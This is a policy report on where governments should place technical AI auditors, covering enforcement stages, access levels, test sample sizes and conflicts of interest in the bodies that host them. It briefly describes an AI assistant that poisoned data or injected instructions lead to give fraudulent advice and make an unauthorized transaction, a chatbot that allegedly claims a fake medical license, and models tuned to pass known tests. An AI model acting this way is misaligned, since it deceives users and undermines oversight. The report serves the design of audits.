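# Where to Place Technical AI Auditors in Government Enforcement

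## What a government AI audit involves and which bodies could carry it out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, its records and its maker's conduct against a law, a standard or a promise. Independent auditors already do comparable work on company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains. Governments need AI auditors because legislatures have begun to pass rules that nobody can enforce without reading code, logs and test results. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act, and officials in the United States and Europe apply older laws on deception, discrimination and personal data to AI products. The legal powers of the body that employs the auditors limit what evidence they can get, and its other duties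 and pay scales affect how candidly they test and who will take the job.

A model evaluation, which tests a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves, is narrower than an audit. Many audits include one, but an auditor who checks whether a developer reported an accident on time may never use the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and government auditors do both.

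An enforcer is a public body that can investigate a breach of law and seek or impose a penalty or an order. The host is the public body that employs the auditors, who answer to its head. One body can be both, as when a state attorney general hires a computer scientist (enforcers usually call such a specialist a technologist). A body can also be only a host. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. Compulsory process is the legal power to demand documents, data, testimony or access. For the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, it includes subpoenas, civil investigative demands and orders for special reports. A court can compel the recipient to comply with any of these, according to the FTC's *Process Enforcement* page.

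### The stages of an enforcement case

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) analyze a hypothetical incident in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which looks things up in a store of documents and can carry out transactions that pass certain checks. Within weeks, its advice is steering customers into a fraudulent investment, and in the end it makes a transaction that nobody authorized. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the store, hostile instructions hidden in text the assistant read, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool.

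To spot such a problem, an enforcer has to draw on many sources, including complaints, press reports, whistleblowers, incident reports and staff who try the product. Here the first sign would probably be several clients complaining about the same investment. An analyst has to notice the cluster, and a technologist has to judge whether it is a pattern or a few unlucky answers. Staff need no legal power to try a product that anyone can buy. Incident-reporting laws add a faster channel for the largest models. New York and Illinois will give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Secrecy matters even at this stage because developers who know the tests can change a model's answers on the test cases and leave the flaw in place, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out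 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers therefore do better with ordinary accounts than with ones that have a government address.

Once a suspicion looks serious, investigators need material that the company may not want to hand over. According to the FTC's 2025 memo on its authority, a civil investigative demand can require existing documents, oral testimony, tangible things, and written reports or answers to questions, while an ordinary FTC subpoena reaches only documents and testimony. Staff can also administer oaths. In November 2023 the Commission approved the use of compulsory process in nonpublic investigations of products that use AI or claim to, according to JD Supra's *FTC Authorizes Issuance of CIDs for AI*. State attorneys general can likewise issue civil investigative demands, subpoena documents and compel testimony before they sue anyone,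 as Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) describes. The technologist's main job at this stage is drafting the demands. Asking for everything about the assistant is likely to produce too many documents, so a useful demand specifies the system prompt (the standing instructions the firm gave the model), the document store, the transaction records and the model version on particular dates.

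Some AI evidence disappears within seconds, while a legal demand can take weeks to enforce. A company that receives an FTC demand has up to 14 days to hold a first meeting with staff and 20 days to petition to narrow or cancel the demand, according to the FTC's guidance for recipients. If the company refuses to comply, the matter can go to court. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' working memory go first, followed closely by the full text that the model had in front of it when it answered, which is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody logged it. Server logs, document stores and records of the assistant's actions last longer. Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training data last longest, but they are mostly held by the developer, out of reach of whoever first noticed the harm. A recipient of an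 FTC demand must stop routine deletion, but this cannot recover data that was never stored, which is why record-keeping duties matter. Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to retain the logs.

FTC investigations are generally nonpublic before a complaint. But a company that formally contests a demand reveals the investigation, because its petition goes on the public record.

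Testing needs machine-learning engineers and statisticians who can set up a controlled comparison. In the invented case, the advisory firm replays recorded inputs and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering. The model's developer, who holds the weights and the training data, traces the behavior to poisoned training examples. The outside regulator, with access only to outputs, can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the firm's finding as medium confidence, the developer's as high and the regulator's as low. That ordering is hard to dispute, although the grades are illustrative and nobody has yet tried the workflow on a body of real investigations.

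Testers need few legal powers beyond those used to gain access. They must work quickly because developers update models without notice. The regulator in the example learns, before it can finish testing, that the model has changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing tool "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behavior and the exact version and settings that produced it. At this stage, testers need to keep both the company's trade secrets and the test questions secret.

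Proving a breach requires showing that the results meet a legal definition. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition mentions training data, so an enforcer could show that clients received misleading advice without finding out why the assistant gave it. The enforcer would need the technical cause mainly to decide whether to charge the firm, the developer or both. This work needs someone who can state what a test supports and defend it against a hostile expert (courts have their own rules on expert evidence). Lawyers control the schedule at this stage, and confidentiality is less strict. The FTC can use a company's documents in an action, but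 it tells the company first so that the company can ask a court to protect them.

Enforcers often neglect the engineering side of a remedy. An order that only forbids an AI assistant from misleading clients is too vague to check. A workable order might require human approval above a certain sum, a stored record of each model version, and a failure rate below a stated ceiling on a stated test. Someone who has built such systems has to judge whether those terms are feasible and address the cause of the problem. The legal power to impose them comes from a settlement or a judgment. A company that settles with the FTC can sign a consent agreement without admitting liability, and the Commission then takes public comment for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. The order is public, but negotiators need confidentiality until the agreement is released for comment.

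Checking that the company carried out the remedy can last for years. Once an FTC order is final, a federal district court can impose a civil penalty for each violation, so the order in a first case often gives the enforcer its leverage in a second. To check compliance, someone reruns the original test on each new version. This is possible only if the enforcer kept the scripts, scoring rules and test questions, and kept the questions secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change, so a single inspection a year after the order would miss much of that change.

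### Testing before release, routine audits and investigations

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs, and specialists disagree about what it covers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it only for scrutiny before deployment and call work after an incident "forensics". Brundage and colleagues want audits to continue through development and deployment. For someone deciding where to put staff, the label matters less than the auditor's relationship with the company, which differs sharply between jobs.

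Testing before release examines what a new model could do if misused or acting on its own, and it requires no suspicion that the developer has broken the law. The developer usually provides the model voluntarily, a short time before launch. UK AISI does this work, as does its American counterpart CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing center, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its present name in 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Testers need deep knowledge of models, fast turnaround and the developer's trust. They produce measurements, which don't settle whether a company has broken the law, because a model with alarming results may be legal and a company that later lies about its product can't use good results as a defense.

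A routine compliance audit checks a company against a fixed list of duties on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. The clearest American example is an Illinois law. From January 1, 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its provisions on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor's report must describe compliance or the lack of it. The EU's regime, by contrast, relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Routine auditors need patience, consistency across companies, and a right to see records, but they seldom need to take a company by surprise.

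An investigation of a suspected breach begins with an allegation about a specific company and period. The company has lawyers and a reason to disclose little. Everything the investigators collect may be challenged in court, so they must record who handled each file and be able to repeat each test. They need secrecy and the power to compel evidence far more than the other two kinds of auditor. They can manage with a narrower knowledge of models, since they have one question to answer and can hire an outside expert for the hard part.

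The same engineer could do all three jobs, but a developer that voluntarily shares an unreleased model in March may be subpoenaed in September, and its staff will remember which engineer visited.

### What each level of access can reveal

Auditors can send inputs to a product and read its outputs through its public interface, which computer scientists call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, argues that every auditor should have at least this access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and because auditors can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, which they could not do with a human recruiter. The paper also treats the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only while the version stays the same, and an outsider usually cannot tell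 when it changes.

Investigators can sometimes get the evidence they need through a product's public interface. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State filed an action against the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging unlicensed practice of medicine. One of its chatbots, Emilie, allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a made-up license number, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). An investigator could establish this by talking to the chatbot, but could not learn that way how often the company's chatbots do this or whether anyone at the company knew.

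A research interface is a connection that the developer opens for chosen testers. Depending on the agreement, they may see the probabilities behind each word, read the model's intermediate reasoning, retrain it on new examples (fine-tuning), or query a version without the usual safety filters. These are forms of what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, meaning a partial view inside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the same term for access to the logs and settings of a company that deploys someone else's model. Unlike the public interface, a research interface lets testers examine parts of the product separately. For example, if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a tester with the unfiltered version can find out whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Fine-tuning can also bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary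 use. But the developer decides what the interface exposes, and the interface doesn't show what has happened to actual customers.

The most extensive access covers weights, logs and staff, each of which provides different evidence. With the weights (white-box access), testers can calculate which inputs are most likely to break the model instead of guessing, and can study the internal mechanisms behind a behavior. Under what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model, so a government would not have to guard a very valuable file. Logs show what the system did to real people. Auditors can learn what the company knew and who approved the release from staff, emails, board minutes and internal test reports. Casper and colleagues call access to such documents and other context "outside-the-box" access,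 and stress that having the weights does not provide it.

For enforcement, a developer's documents are often more useful than access to its model's weights. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists violations of New York's frontier model law, including failing to file a required document, making a false or misleading statement about the developer's safety framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. An investigator could prove most of these with records and testimony alone. Testing the model helps most in checking whether the developer followed its framework and whether its statements about the model's behavior are true.

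Even an auditor with generous access cannot easily confirm that the company has shown every relevant system, training run and decision. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and they judge that auditors cannot yet feasibly reach the levels of assurance needed to rule out serious deception. Compulsory process does not solve this problem, but testimony under oath and the threat of a contempt ruling make concealment riskier than in a voluntary audit.

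### How many tests an auditor needs

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of relevant conversations, and testers want a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1% this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For p = 0.1% it gives about 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a good approximation. Smaller tests catch failures less often than people tend to expect. A hundred trials at a 1% failure rate have a 63% chance of showing a failure, and 299 trials at a 0.1% rate have only a 26% chance. If a remedial order caps the failure rate at 0.1%, an inspector who wants 95% confidence needs about 2,995 runs without a failure at every check. Even if a machine produces those answers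 quickly, a nurse who spends a minute reading each one needs about 50 hours.

The chance of catching a rare failure depends heavily on whether the trials are independent. Testers who write 30 questions and run each ten times have 300 trials, but if the failure depends entirely on the question, these count as only 30 independent trials, and the chance of catching a 1% problem drops to 26%. Finding one failure proves that failure is possible but gives little information about how common it is. A single failure in 299 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%. An enforcer who wants to tell a court how many customers were harmed needs a larger sample or the company's logs.

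Now take a hiring tool that selects 50% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. The auditors want to test for a difference at the 5% significance level, meaning they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the groups fare equally. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

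The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom term is the square of the gap, so smaller gaps require many more cases. If the rates were 50% and 45%, the auditors would need about 1,560 cases per group. Uneven groups also require a larger sample. Where the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants, a random sample needs about 2,100 people in all to have the same power as 770 split evenly.

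Both 385 and 2,100 are small numbers for a computer, but auditors can usually run the chatbot test from outside and usually cannot run the hiring test that way. Anyone can open a chatbot account, whereas a hiring tool normally runs inside an employer's recruitment system, with a cut-off score the employer chose, and gives its results to the employer and not to the applicant. Selection rates describe real applicants, and the employer or its vendor holds the records of who applied and who got through. Group membership may be recorded in a separate personnel file or not at all. Auditors who can reach the tool could submit invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, which is a sound way to find out whether the name alone changes the score. This would miss a tool that disadvantages a group through school, postcode or gaps in employment. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes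 how outside auditors examined pymetrics' candidate-screening software with the company's cooperation and grey-box access. An enforcer needs compulsory process to run the same test on a company that does not cooperate.

### The possible hosts and today's enforcers

Six kinds of body could host or supervise technical AI auditors. A prosecutor's office, in the United States usually that of a state attorney general, can handle a case from the first complaint through trial. A consumer protection or privacy agency, such as the FTC or California's CalPrivacy, routinely investigates companies. A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurement methods and does not prosecute. A dedicated AI institute, such as UK AISI or CAISSI, brings together specialists in frontier models and depends heavily on developers' cooperation. A sector regulator, such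 as one for banks or medical devices, knows its industry well and can often threaten a company's license; New York has placed its new frontier AI office in its Department of Financial Services. Private auditors can also conduct audits under public supervision, and some proposals would have a government license or recognize them as independent verification organizations.

In the United States, the states do most of the enforcement. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security + AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts 43 state actions on privacy, security and AI from January to April 2026, 12 of which concerned AI. The firm's tracker includes published statements of priorities as well as investigations and lawsuits, so the number of contested AI cases is smaller than 12.

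The newer AI statutes also rely on attorneys general for enforcement. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the frontier law, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and these are capped at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Illinois gives its attorney general exclusive enforcement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York uses the same amounts but divides enforcement. Troutman Pepper Locke names the Department of Financial Services as the enforcer. According to Wiley Rein's more detailed account of the final text, the attorney general imposes the main penalties, while an office in the Department receives reports, writes rules and can fine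 developers $1,000 a day over missing or false disclosure statements. The agency that first receives incident reports in New York will therefore be separate from the one that can sue over them. California has a similar division, since developers there report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

Colorado's position is less settled. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. The state attorney general must write rules before then, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The federal government opposes much of this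 state activity. In December 2025 the president ordered the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). A House bill introduced in June 2026 would suspend enforcement of state laws on frontier AI for three years.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national authorities handle most other AI systems. In the UK, each regulator applies existing laws within its own field.

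| Law | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, section 5 (unfair or deceptive practices) | FTC | In force |
| US states: consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws | Mainly state attorneys general; CalPrivacy for privacy in California | In force |
| California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
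| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Attorney general | Takes effect January 1, 2027; yearly audits from 2028 |
| Colorado: automated decision-making law (SB 26-189) | Attorney general | Takes effect January 1, 2027, unless the xAI suit delays it |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
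| EU: AI Act, other AI systems | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | Applies in phases; bans on certain uses since February 2025 |
| UK: data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office or its successor, the Information Commission | In force |
| UK: Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator | In force, in phases |
| UK: consumer protection law | Competition and Markets Authority, with local trading standards offices | In force |

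## Checking whether the host's other duties will distort the testing

Almost every organization that could host government AI auditors already has other duties. Prosecutors have to win cases, commerce departments have to help industry grow, AI institutes have to stay on good terms with the developers that lend them models, and all of them answer to politicians. When one of these duties clashes with honest testing, the host has a mission conflict. This can distort the results even if nobody lies, because testers choose which questions to ask, how often to ask them, what counts as a failure and which results to report. They may be able to defend each choice even if all of them bias the results in the same direction.

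Suppose a hiring tool treats everyone equally, and an auditor who wants to bring a case compares selection rates for ten groups, each at the 5% significance level. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks discriminatory is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An auditor who would rather see a product pass can run too few trials. For example, 100 trials will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure about 90% of the time. Both auditors could publish accurate numbers, and readers could catch these problems only if the reports listed every comparison and the number of trials.

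### Testing for the side that wants to win

Many crime laboratories belong to police departments and have faced this conflict for decades. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that Congress pay states and cities to remove public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. Independent laboratories could set their own budget priorities and resolve the cultural pressure of working within an agency that has a different mission, according to Lab Manager's *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*. The committee did not judge past convictions, so its report does not show how often this arrangement had produced wrong results.

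Studies of real court cases have found that experts lean toward the side that hired them. But *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that these studies cannot show why, because they are not true experiments. Lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested that question with an experiment. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two standard tools for assessing offenders, in return for scoring some case files later at $100 each. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes what followed. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back three weeks later. Each talked for about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked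 for the defense. They then all scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth.

On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 40-point scale that relies heavily on judgment, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as they would be in a trial. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, but ordinary error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The gaps were smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which leaves less room for judgment. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. Only four participants guessed that the job was fictional. When the researchers later showed them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the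 participants generally named colleagues unlike themselves, so asking testers whether they feel pressure is a poor check.

The results of later experiments are less clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous child abuse case and told them that the defense, the victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by employer (p = 0.06). The evidence they called most important did, but only barely (p = 0.047), and the defense's experts put more weight on material that undermined the allegation. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, which made no significant difference. Two earlier studies used the same materials as each other, but the bias appeared in only one.

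The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but training people to be careful looks like a weak remedy. AI auditors have some advantages over psychologists. A script can score thousands of answers by a fixed rule, and a well-funded developer can rerun the test and challenge it. But the auditors write the questions and the scoring rule, which gives them discretion that the experts in the Murrie experiment did not have. They would also spend years among prosecutors, compared with 15 minutes in the experiment.

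The clearest warning sign is money or promotion that depends on how cases end. Big Think mentions a paper on parts of the United States where forensic laboratories are paid when their findings lead to guilty verdicts. Outsiders can look for similar incentives in budget documents, job descriptions and promotion criteria. They can also ask for the tests that cleared a company. If an office has sued over all twenty products it tested, it either chooses its targets very well or is not disclosing its negative results.

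### What changed in Houston

In 2003 the New York Times called Houston's police crime laboratory one of the worst in the country (Just Science, *Just Blind Proficiency Testing*). The city eventually took the laboratory away from the police and created an independent nonprofit corporation, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which took over in April 2014 (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

The new management limited what analysts know. Its managers act as intermediaries between analysts and the people who request tests, and withhold case details that are irrelevant to the analysis, according to Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind*. The Center also began mixing made-up cases with real ones, so that analysts would not know when they were being checked. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes the program, by then running in six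 disciplines, as a way to find the laboratory's actual error rates.

From 2015 to 2018 the quality staff submitted 973 planted samples. Analysts completed 901, recognized 51 as tests and got none wrong. If the samples were independent and typical, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Firearms examiners made 570 determinations in 51 planted cases through June 2021 without an unsatisfactory result, but they answered "inconclusive" on 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. A laboratory can keep its error rate very low by declining to answer, so anyone judging a testing team should ask for both its error rate and its inconclusive rate.

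The Houston case doesn't prove that independence caused the improvement, because new managers, blind checks and a new legal status all arrived within about two years of each other. A police laboratory could have adopted the blind checks without becoming independent. This is encouraging for AI auditors, because test cases are easy to plant. A quality officer could give the auditors two unlabeled versions of a chatbot, one with a known flaw and one without, and see whether they can tell them apart. This check would work as well in a prosecutor's office as in an independent institute.

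### Promoting the industry under test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1964 and 1965, staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory revised an earlier estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident and found that, with larger reactors, it could be much worse. The Commission did not publish the work, and the documents came out only in 1973. Officials had an argument for caution, since the estimate concerned a worst case and gave little indication of how likely it was, but they were also responsible for building the industry.

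Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled licensing and safety, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, handled development. The Act also gave the regulator its own research office, so that it could order safety tests without asking the promoters. Much of the work still took place in national laboratories that the development agency owned, though, and most of the regulatory staff came from the old Commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator.

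The offshore oil case involved money more directly. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. Faster drilling helped with leasing and royalties but made inspection harder. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge spill. The next month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency to be broken up. By October 2011, separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The results were mixed. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in oversight.

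We cannot know what would have happened without either split, and in both cases old habits and shortages partly persisted afterward. The analogy with AI is closest where a ministry tests models while it also funds, buys or exports them. One of the main purposes of the US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is to promote American business. However, most AI testers cannot stop a release, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could refuse a license. If a government separates testers from promoters without giving the testers any powers, it may get honest reports that nobody has to act on.

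An outsider can check whether the host's annual report counts investment and exports as successes, and whether the officials who approve test reports also have to court the companies. Long gaps between a test and its publication deserve an explanation, especially if good results come out faster than bad ones. It also matters whether staff leave for jobs at the companies they test. In 2010, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an offshore inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

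### The same bank under two examiners

Bank supervision provides a better measurement of how an examiner's employer affects ratings. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both use the CAMELS scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The schedule determines who comes next, so neither the bank nor the examiner can pick the other. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 through 2010.

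Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did. Ratings rarely change, so even this small gap is about a third of the typical variation within one bank. Federal agencies made 3,665 of the 5,946 downgrades, or 62%, and state agencies made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The gap was widest for the quality of management (0.119 points), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity, meaning ready access to cash (0.057 points).

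The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state regulators' professional association, objected to an early draft. CSBS (2012) rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be correct, and argued that local examiners understand conditions that a national agency can miss. It also said that state and federal staff coordinate so closely that their examinations are not independent. This last objection is partly valid for the larger banks, which state and federal staff often examine together, but Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded those banks.

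On balance, the evidence favors the stricter federal examiners, though not by enough to dismiss local knowledge. A bank whose past gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress later, even after the economists adjusted for its average rating and for how much the examiners disagreed in either direction. They found no sign that federal toughness reduced lending. They acknowledged that these patterns do not establish cause, and in the abstract of the published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), they claim only that the inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

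State examiners were most lenient where the local economy was weak, and unemployment was the best predictor of leniency. Another explanation was that some state agencies lacked money and skilled staff. The economists found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. A state whose budget depends on AI companies may therefore have more lenient auditors even without corruption. An understaffed team can also look captured by the industry when it needs a bigger budget.

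Some banks also started adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examination. A developer that knows when the strict tester is coming can likewise adjust its model before the test.

The comparison is limited because bank examiners share a mature rating scale and see thousands of banks, while AI auditors have no common scale and only a handful of frontier developers to examine. Governments could still borrow the design by having two teams with different employers test the same model version under the same written plan. The gap between their results would directly measure the effect of the employer, at least for that kind of test.

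### Keeping companies' cooperation

If an institute tests models by invitation, the developer can withdraw access at any time. This gives the institute's managers a reason to let the developer narrow the test, to describe a failure without naming the product, or to hold a report until after the launch. The developer may never have to make a threat, since everyone involved knows it can end the arrangement.

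Banks have used a similar power to leave. American banks can change regulators by changing their charter, the license under which they operate. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007, moving to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision. Agarwal and colleagues cite the move as a case of choosing a regulator, because one of Countrywide's previous regulators had been looking harder at its property appraisals and another had criticized a risky type of mortgage it sold. They also note that state banking departments often advertise their "accessibility" as an advantage of a state charter. CSBS disputes that state and federal supervisors compete, and describes a "productive tension" between them. Leaving is easier for AI developers, because a bank that leaves one supervisor must accept another, while a developer that leaves a voluntary program may face no tester at all.

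The public benefits when testers privately report a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, even if nobody reads about it. Aviation regulators likewise protect people who report their own mistakes. But private testing becomes a problem when a minister or a company cites the tests as proof that a model is safe. The problem is worse when the developer pays a private auditor to do the testing.

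Outsiders can compare the models an institute says it has tested with the reports it has published, and count how many of those reports contain anything the developer would dislike. The institute's access agreement with the developer is even more useful, if the institute will release it. Such agreements normally let the developer correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but a right to block publication, or to end access after an unwelcome report, gives the developer influence over what the institute reports.

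### Answering to politicians

Political superiors can usually influence testing without changing a number, by deciding which companies the auditors test, when the results come out and who keeps their job. On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak jobs figures and large downward revisions for earlier months. He said the numbers were rigged and offered no evidence. The dismissal came too late to soften those figures, but a dismissal like this could make the next official hesitate to release unfavorable ones.

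AI auditors would in some ways have less protection from political pressure than statisticians. A monthly jobs report has a fixed date and a long-established method, so people notice if it is late or different. An AI test may have neither, and if officials cancel one, the public may never learn it was planned. That pressure can also make testing harsher. A government might want alarming results about models from a foreign competitor or a company that has criticized it, and reassuring results about models from a domestic company it favors. An elected attorney general faces this conflict and also wants to win elections, and a famous defendant is useful in a campaign. The Commerce Department's model-testing center sits under a cabinet secretary, so it faces the same conflict without the election motive.

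Evidence on this conflict comes mostly from episodes like the 2025 dismissal, which show that pressure exists but not how much it changes test results. The warning signs are fairly easy to see and include a head whom a politician can dismiss without giving a reason, reports that need a press office's approval, tests that cover only foreign or disfavored companies, and publication dates that keep changing around elections or trade talks. Several resignations from one testing team within a few months should also prompt questions.

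### What separation costs

Some criminologists think the National Academies committee worried too much about convicting innocent people and too little about letting guilty ones go. Their main example is the sexual assault kit, the physical evidence that medical staff collect from a victim. A survey of 120 laboratories and more than 1,600 police departments in 2002 and 2003 found nearly 170,000 kits that the police had never sent for testing. Many laboratories didn't know the kits existed. Houston responded by having the laboratory, detectives, prosecutors and victims' advocates work more closely together, and the critics fear that laboratory independence would make this harder.

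The example is weaker than it looks, because the kits piled up while many laboratories were already part of police departments. Houston's laboratory still belonged to the police when officers found untested kits while preparing to move evidence into a new storage building. Being in the same organization did not make police and laboratory staff talk to each other. The critics are right, though, that testers need a steady flow of requests and some feedback on whether their results were useful.

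Delays caused by separation are probably more harmful in AI work than in most forensic work, because a developer can replace a model while a request sits in another agency's queue, whereas a DNA sample can be kept in a freezer. Separation can also leave testers without context. A tester who knows only that a chatbot "may give bad financial advice" will write worse questions than one who has read the complaints. Houston's managers suggest a compromise in which testers receive the transcripts, the model version and the settings, but not the legal theory or what the investigators hope to find. A case manager inside a prosecutor's office can also sort information this way.

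A separate team also loses influence. CSBS points out that bank supervisors settle many problems without a downgrade or a formal order, which they can do because the people who find a problem also deal with the bank's managers. An independent testing body has to persuade somebody else to act. Separation therefore does harm mainly during early investigation, when speed and context matter most, and helps most with the final measurement that a court or the public will rely on. A host could let its own staff explore a suspected problem and have a second team, which does not know the expected answer, run the decisive test. It could also protect testers' pay, promotion and right to publish while keeping them in-house.

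### Questions to put to a proposed host

These questions apply to all six kinds of host. Documents are better answers than assurances, because most of the experts in the Murrie experiment thought that bias affected other experts but not themselves.

- Who decides the testers' pay and promotion, and does either depend on cases won, settlements or investment attracted?
- Does any of the testing budget come from penalties, or from the companies under test?
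- Does the host also fund, buy, export or promote AI products? If so, who settles a disagreement between that side and the testers?
- Do testers record their questions, number of trials and definition of failure before they start, in a file that they cannot later change?
- How many tests in the past two years found nothing wrong, and where can a defendant or the public read them?
- What may a company do to a report before publication? Ask for the text of the agreement.
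- If the largest developer withdrew its cooperation tomorrow, what could the team still test, and under what legal power?
- Who can dismiss the head of testing, and for what reasons? Who must approve a report before it comes out?
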